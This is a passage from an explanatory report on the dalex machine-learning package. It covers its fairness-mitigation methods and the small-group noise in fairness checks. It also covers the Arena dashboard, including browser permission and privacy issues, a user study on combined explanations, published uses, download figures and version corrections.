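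Like `reweight`, `resample` is meant to bring about statistical parity, but it does so by duplicating some rows and leaving out others. The "uniform" version picks these rows at random within each combination of group and outcome, while the "preferential" version picks them by predicted probabilities that the user supplies.

`roc_pivot` changes predictions close to the cutoff without changing the model. In the R version (fairmodels' *R/roc_pivot.R*), it moves unprivileged people with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5 to the same distance above 0.5, so 0.45 becomes 0.55. It moves privileged people between 0.5 and 0.6 down in the same way. This gives the same decisions as a cutoff of 0.4 for unprivileged people and 0.6 for privileged people. Wiśniewski and Biecek concede that separate cutoffs may be unfair to individuals, because two similar people can get different outcomes. This objection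 applies equally to `roc_pivot`.

According to the fairmodels documentation, the Explainer from `roc_pivot` contains the new predictions but the old prediction function, so explanations computed from it may still describe the original model.

The Warsaw notebook first removes gender from the model, then applies each method to the reduced model. The counts of predicted survivors again follow from the printed scores:

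| Model | Women predicted to survive (of 169) | Men predicted to survive (of 560) | STP ratio | TPR ratio | PPV ratio | FPR ratio | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gender | 147 | 42 | 11.6 | 4.56 | 1.29 | 17.1 | 79.4% |
| Without gender | 69 | 76 | 3.0 | 1.79 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 75.0% |
| `resample` (preferential) | 68 | 81 | 2.77 | 1.70 | 2.01 | 0.80 | 75.0% |
| `reweight` | 55 | 73 | 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.99 | 0.89 | 73.3% |
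| `roc_pivot` | 78 | 70 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.99 | 1.59 | 75.4% |

All five remain "not fair", even though the notebook loosens epsilon to 0.66 for the last four. Removing gender brings most ratios closer to 1, but largely by making the model worse at recognising women who survived. It gets 110 of the 169 women right, compared with 130 before. After reweighting, the number falls to 98. Predicting that every woman survived would get 118 right.

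`roc_pivot` worsened statistical parity, raising the ratio from 3.0 to 3.696, because men had the privileged label. With that label, the function could only raise women's predictions and lower men's. It added nine women to the predicted survivors and removed six men, which widened a gap that already favoured women. Accuracy rose slightly because seven of those nine women had survived. If women had been labelled privileged, the function could only have removed women from the predicted survivors and added men, so the ratio could not have risen above 3.0. The notebook attributes the mixed results to a trade-off between fairness metrics, but the choice of privileged group is a simpler explanation.

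Two other results support this explanation. `reweight` and `resample`, which use the data to identify the group that is ahead without the user naming it, both narrowed the gap. `roc_pivot` helped in fairmodels' *Model, explanation & bias*, a tutorial on predicting which of 32,561 people earn over $50,000 a year, where men are both the named group and the one actually ahead. The model went from passing two of the five tests to passing three, and its total loss (the sum of |ln(ratio)| over the five scores, where zero means perfect equality) fell from 2.03 to 1.34. Before using `roc_pivot`, a user should therefore check which group has the higher rate of favourable predictions and give that group the label.

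The income tutorial also shows that the methods can be hard to rank. Reweighting passed four tests with a total loss of 1.20. Uniform resampling had a smaller loss, 1.09, but passed only two. Preferential resampling did best on statistical parity, the score it was meant to improve, but raised the total loss to 2.64.

### Chance in small groups

The check prints its ratios to six decimal places, with no confidence interval, significance test or warning about small groups. In the Titanic model without gender, the false positive rate for women is based on 5 errors among the 51 women who died. The ratio of 1.08 is well within the limits set by the default epsilon, but one more error would have raised it to about 1.3, which is outside them. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.45 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with a large disadvantage for either sex.

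The problem can also produce false alarms. If women and men both had an underlying false positive rate of 9%, groups of this size would break the default limits by chance in about 60% of samples. Checking more groups and more scores makes a false alarm more likely. Wiśniewski and Biecek recommend checking fairness on a separate test set, because results on the training data can look too good, but a small test set makes the noise worse. Some other software accounts for this noise. The Seldonian Toolkit, for example, uses confidence bounds when it trains models under fairness constraints. dalex users have to add confidence bounds themselves, for instance by recomputing the ratios on many random resamples of the test set.

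But larger groups can hide bias. A model that approves every young man and every older woman but nobody else could have equal approval rates by sex and by age. Comparing Wiśniewski's four groups would reveal this, but dalex examines only the groups that the user defines. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), another Python toolkit, offers maximum subgroup discrepancy, a measure of the largest gap across combinations of traits such as sex and age. Finer groups contain fewer people, so the analyst has to balance the risk of missing a real gap against the risk of mistaking noise for one.

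### Models that predict a quantity

A model that predicts a salary or a price has no true or false positives, so dalex uses a different, experimental check for regression. ModelOriented's *fairness check regression*, the manual page for the R counterpart, describes the check as approximating independence, separation and sufficiency by "probabilistic classification". Roughly, an auxiliary model predicts each person's group from the original model's predictions. If it does no better than chance, the predictions carry no information about the group, and the independence score is close to 1. The other two scores also take the true outcome into account. A weak auxiliary model could make a biased model look fair.

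## How do people use dalex, in the Arena dashboard and in published work?

dalex's explanations and fairness checks normally come out of code one chart at a time. Arena collects them in a browser window, where a user can put charts for different models or different people next to each other. R-bloggers' *Juxtapose ML models in the Arena. Let the most credible one win!*, the tool's announcement, gives the COVID-19 pandemic as a reason for building it. Most predictive models assume that the future will resemble the past, and the pandemic showed how easily that can fail. Two models with the same accuracy on old data may behave very differently on new data, and comparing their explanations is one way to decide which to believe.

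### From a model to a dashboard

A user who already has two Explainers needs only a few more lines:

```python
arena = dx.Arena()
arena.push_model(forest_explainer)
arena.push_model(logistic_explainer)
arena.push_observations(passengers)
arena.push_dataset(titanic, target="survived", label="Titanic")
arena.run_server()
```

According to Baniecki and colleagues' documentation for version 1.4.0, `push_model` adds an Explainer, which must have its own label. `push_observations` adds the people or cases to explain and takes their names from the table's row names. `push_dataset` adds a table that includes the true outcomes, for charts of the data such as histograms.

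`run_server` then starts a web server on the user's computer, by default at 127.0.0.1, and prints a link. The link opens the Arena page at arena.drwhy.ai and gives it the server's address. When the user selects a chart, the page requests it from the server. dalex computes the result, sends it back, and keeps a copy, so the same chart appears faster the second time.

The tutorial for ArenaR, the R package that does the same job, compares three models of survival on the Titanic: a random forest, a boosted model of 500 trees and a logistic regression. It explains their predictions for three passengers, including the eight-year-old Johnny D. In the logistic regression, predicted survival can only rise or fall steadily with age, while the two tree-based models can give young children a large advantage that disappears by adolescence. Placing two what-if curves side by side would reveal this difference,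 which an accuracy score wouldn't show.

The page can also show dalex's fairness charts. In live mode, the user can edit a passenger's details in the browser and see how the predictions change.

### Live mode, saved files and confidential data

Live mode works only while Python is running. `save` instead computes every chart in advance and writes them all to one file, so a colleague can explore the results without Python or the model.

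The number of charts grows quickly, though. Three models, 100 observations and seven columns produce 2,100 what-if profiles, 300 break-down charts and 300 Shapley charts. ModelOriented's *Static Arena*, a guide to the R version, warns that generating many charts takes time and makes the file larger, so its example includes only flats built in 2009 or later. *Step 10. Model Deployment*, a chapter from dalex's research group, recommends live mode for large datasets and many models.

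The `upload` method computes the same file and puts it on GitHub Gist, a file-sharing service. This is convenient for public data but risky for anything else, because even a "secret" gist is open to anyone who has its address, and the Arena link contains that address. By default, the file includes the details of each observation, such as a patient's age and test results. Setting `enable_attributes=False` leaves these details out, but the charts may still reveal some of them. `upload` is therefore unsuitable for data about a hospital's real patients or a bank's real customers.

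Live mode is safer, because with the default settings the data travel only between Python and a browser on the same machine. The user still has to trust the code that the Arena page runs. An organisation that doesn't want to trust that code can build its own copy of the dashboard from ModelOriented's open-source *Arena* repository and pass its address to `run_server`. Keeping the default `host` setting is also safer, since `run_server` has no password option and a different setting could let other computers reach the server.

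### A new obstacle in the browser

Live mode requires a public website to contact a server on the user's computer, which browsers have started to restrict. Chrome (2025) announced that websites would need the user's permission for such requests, because malicious sites can use them to attack routers and other devices. Chromestatus, in *Intent to Extend Experiment*, confirms that the restriction took effect in Chrome 142. Microsoft's Edge has had the same prompt since version 143, according to Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025). Visualware (2026), a maker of network-testing software, reports that Brave and Opera also restrict these requests, but found that Firefox and Safari did not yet do so.

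These rules should not stop Arena from working. According to MDN's *Local network access*, a reference guide for web developers, the browser shows a permission dialog and lets the request through if the user agrees. Agreeing also lifts the usual ban on a secure page loading data over an unencrypted connection, which dalex's server uses. A user who clicks "Block" will probably see a dashboard with no data. The same could happen at a company that uses Chrome's administrator settings to refuse such requests.

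dalex's developers have not changed Arena to deal with this. The last Arena entry in the changelog by Baniecki and colleagues dates from February 2023 and repairs some missing data charts. There are two ways to avoid the prompt. A dashboard running on the same computer as Python doesn't trigger it, and neither does a file on GitHub Gist, because Gist is on the public internet.

The R version, *arenar*, looks more neglected. Piątyszek and Biecek (2020) published its latest release in October 2020, and R's main package archive gave them until 31 August 2026 to fix problems found by its automatic checks.

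### Why show several explanations together?

The reasoning behind such dashboards comes from Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*. They argue that it makes no sense to ask which explanation method is best, because each one answers a different question and usually raises another. Their example is a model that values football players and puts Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million. An analyst might ask six questions in turn:

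1. **What affects his estimated value most?** Break-down or Shapley values show that his reactions and ball control raise it most, and that only his age lowers it.
2. **What if he were younger or older?** His what-if profile varies more than threefold between the lowest and highest ages.
3. **How many players are his age?** A histogram shows that the vast majority are younger, so the model may be unreliable for players like him.
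4. **Is the effect of age typical?** Partial dependence shows that, on average, age reduces a player's predicted value about fivefold.
5. **Do the original data show the same pattern?** A chart of actual values by age allows a comparison. The two could differ because young players tend to be less skilled, while partial dependence varies age and leaves skill unchanged.
6. **Which columns matter most for all players?** Permutation importance picks out reactions, age and ball control.

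The third question shows why this approach is useful, because an analyst who stopped after the second would have a precise-looking curve without knowing that it is based on few players of Ronaldo's age.

Baniecki and colleagues turn such sequences into a formal grammar, like the rules that define a programming language's syntax. They sort 17 methods by what they describe (the data, the whole model or one prediction) and how (by parts, by profile or by distribution). The rules determine which method can follow which. For example, after dividing one prediction among the columns, the analyst can select a column and draw its what-if profile, then plot a histogram of that column or its partial dependence. The analyst can also stop there, since most steps are optional.

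The grammar therefore lists sensible next steps without ranking them, and an analyst could follow every rule and never look at the histogram. Another weakness is that break-down, what-if profiles and partial dependence all rely on artificial rows, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Baniecki and colleagues built modelStudio around the grammar. This R package writes a whole dashboard into one web page. The researchers mention Arena only in a comparison of similar tools.

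### Do more explanations help people?

Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether seeing several explanations helps people notice a model's mistakes. They trained a random forest on 390 patients admitted to a Polish hospital with COVID-19, to predict who would develop acute kidney injury. They then showed participants 12 patients, six of whom the model had classified wrongly, and asked each time whether the prediction was correct. Participants answered three times per patient, with more evidence on each screen:

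| Evidence on screen | Correct answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Break-down chart | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| The same, plus a what-if profile of the most important column | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus Shapley values and a second what-if profile | 65.8% | 35.3% |

"Confident" means that a participant answered "definitely" instead of "rather" or "I don't know". The results come from 30 people. Another 15 did not finish, and the researchers excluded one who had answered "I don't know" throughout. The improvement in correct answers from the first screen to the third is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 in one test and 0.004 in another).

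Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first what-if profile. The third screen added only 2.2 percentage points on average and sometimes lowered accuracy. For one patient, correct answers rose from 10% to 53% on the second screen and then fell to 33% on the third. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of analysing so many charts.

Part of the improvement also reflects a greater willingness to answer, as the share of "I don't know" responses, which counted as incorrect, fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. Among the remaining answers, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%, a useful gain but smaller than the headline figure.

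The design leaves other explanations open, because everyone saw the screens in the same order and no comparison group simply had more time to think about the first chart. The researchers also picked the 12 patients from a group of 24, keeping those on which three experts agreed most after seeing the full set of explanations. They did this to avoid relying on their own judgement, but it may have favoured cases where the full set was especially clear. Although they describe their participants as machine-learning experts, 17 of the 31 who completed the questionnaire were third-year undergraduates.

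The study's main limitation is that participants saw fixed pictures in a questionnaire instead of using a dashboard, so they could not choose the next chart. The results support showing complementary explanations together, but they are not evidence that people do better with modelStudio or Arena, where users have to find the helpful charts themselves.

### dalex in published research

*Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research* (Braham, Ruddock and Hardin, 2025), a materials science paper from outside the developers' group, uses dalex to show other researchers how explanation methods work. Its model predicts the hardness of metal alloys from the share of each element and the crystal structures present. Two of the three researchers work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

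Braham and colleagues used `predict_parts` to explain one alloy, which had a predicted hardness of 552.6 against an average of 462.5. Its iron content raised the prediction by 8.3 in one break-down order but lowered it by 34.7 in the reverse order. A researcher who saw only one of these charts could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether to add iron, so the team also computed Shapley values.

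In the what-if profile for this alloy, adding titanium raised the predicted hardness until it levelled off, but across the whole dataset, the average Shapley value of titanium fell as its share increased. Braham and colleagues suggest that the alloy belongs to a subgroup that behaves differently from the majority. They recommend looking at the data more closely, which is the kind of follow-up the grammar is meant to encourage.

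They call dalex "an excellent available XAI library" (XAI stands for explainable AI) and praise its documentation and range of methods. But their work was a demonstration on a simplified dataset and did not lead to a new alloy. They do not mention using Arena or the fairness module, and alloys have no protected attributes to check.

Recent outside studies that use those two parts of dalex are hard to find, even in medicine, where both would be useful. In *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care*, Nanevski, Jäger and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients would fall, using records of 931,726 patients from a German university hospital and 12,773 from a geriatric hospital. They explained their models with the shap package instead of dalex, but judged fairness by the same limits as dalex's fairness check, 0.8 and 1.25.

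Nanevski and colleagues adapted the test because only 1.1% of the university hospital's patients had a fall, and such rare events can make the ratios unstable. If 2% of alarms are correct for one group and 3% for another, the ratio is 0.67, which fails the test. The same alarms are 98% and 97% false, a ratio of 1.01, which passes. They therefore compared false alarms and missed falls. dalex compares correct alarms (PPV) and detected falls (TPR), so it could give a different result on the same predictions.

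Unlike dalex, they also reported how much each ratio varied when they repeated the analysis on different parts of the data. At the university hospital, the false-alarm ratio for patients in their fifties compared with those in their thirties was 1.42, which is outside the limits. But its 90% interval ran from 0.96 to 1.54, so the evidence of unequal treatment is weak.

### Teaching and downloads

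dalex also has a place in university teaching. In November 2022, the University of Warsaw used it in a master's course on explainable machine learning. Students worked with the same Titanic model over several homework assignments and checked its fairness in the sixth. The course materials name Biecek and Baniecki, so this is evidence that dalex is suitable for teaching, but not that other universities have adopted it.

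At one point in 2026, Pepy, a website that tracks downloads of Python packages, showed 1,338,687 total downloads of dalex, including 37,267 in the previous 30 days. These counts give only a rough idea of how widely dalex is used, because one person may install the package many times and the counts include downloads by automated systems that reinstall it whenever they test software.

The figures for individual versions suggest that many downloads come from automated systems. Over the previous quarter, version 1.8.0 accounted for 67.2% of downloads and version 1.5.0, from 2022, for 27.2%. A few automated systems or other packages probably request 1.5.0 specifically. Old versions of Python don't explain its share, because Python's installer normally picks the newest release that will run, and for Python 3.7 that is 1.6.0, which had only 369 downloads. A one-line code change in one of those systems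 or packages could therefore sharply reduce total downloads without dalex losing many human users.

### Repeating an old analysis

Anyone who repeats an old dalex analysis may get different numbers from the same model and data, because the developers have corrected several calculations. The changelog by Baniecki and colleagues lists these changes:

| Version | Date | Change | Results to check |
|---|---|---|---|
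| 0.2.0 | August 2020 | The `auc` option now measures 1 − AUC | Column importances that used this option |
| 0.2.1 | August 2020 | Corrected Shapley and ALE calculations | All earlier results from either method |
| 0.4.1 | December 2020 | Repaired number columns in two practice datasets, `dragons` and `hr` | Exercises that used them |
| 1.1.0 | April 2021 | Corrected random seeds in parallel runs | Random methods run on several processors |
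| 1.2.0 | May 2021 | Corrected the sampling of rows | Results computed from a sample |
| 1.4.0 | September 2021 | Improved the calculation of AUC | AUC scores and importances based on them |
| 1.7.0 | February 2024 | Corrected a constant in the bell-shaped weighting | ALE curves, though probably unaffected |

The sampling correction may affect the most people, because dalex has sampled rows by default for partial dependence and column importance since August 2020. Anyone who used those defaults on a large table before the correction may have results from a poorly chosen sample. The AUC change also affects the default column importances of classification models.

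Before the correction in version 1.7.0, the formula made every weight about 44% too small. The error probably matters less than its size suggests. If dalex divides by the sum of the weights, as a weighted average normally does, the error cancels out and the curve stays the same.

Other corrections affected only the charts. For example, before version 1.1.0, break-down charts could display the "all other factors" bar wrongly when the user limited the number of columns shown. In such cases, the `result` table is a better record than a saved chart.

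Reproducing a published number exactly requires the original version of dalex, the same data and random seed, and the same number of parallel processes. The Warsaw notebook prints the versions of its main packages. It used pandas 1.3.5, which is too old for the current dalex, so repeating the analysis exactly requires an older Python setup.

Rerunning the analysis in the newest version with several random seeds is a better way to check whether an old conclusion still holds. If the old result falls within the variation between seeds, the corrections probably made no practical difference.
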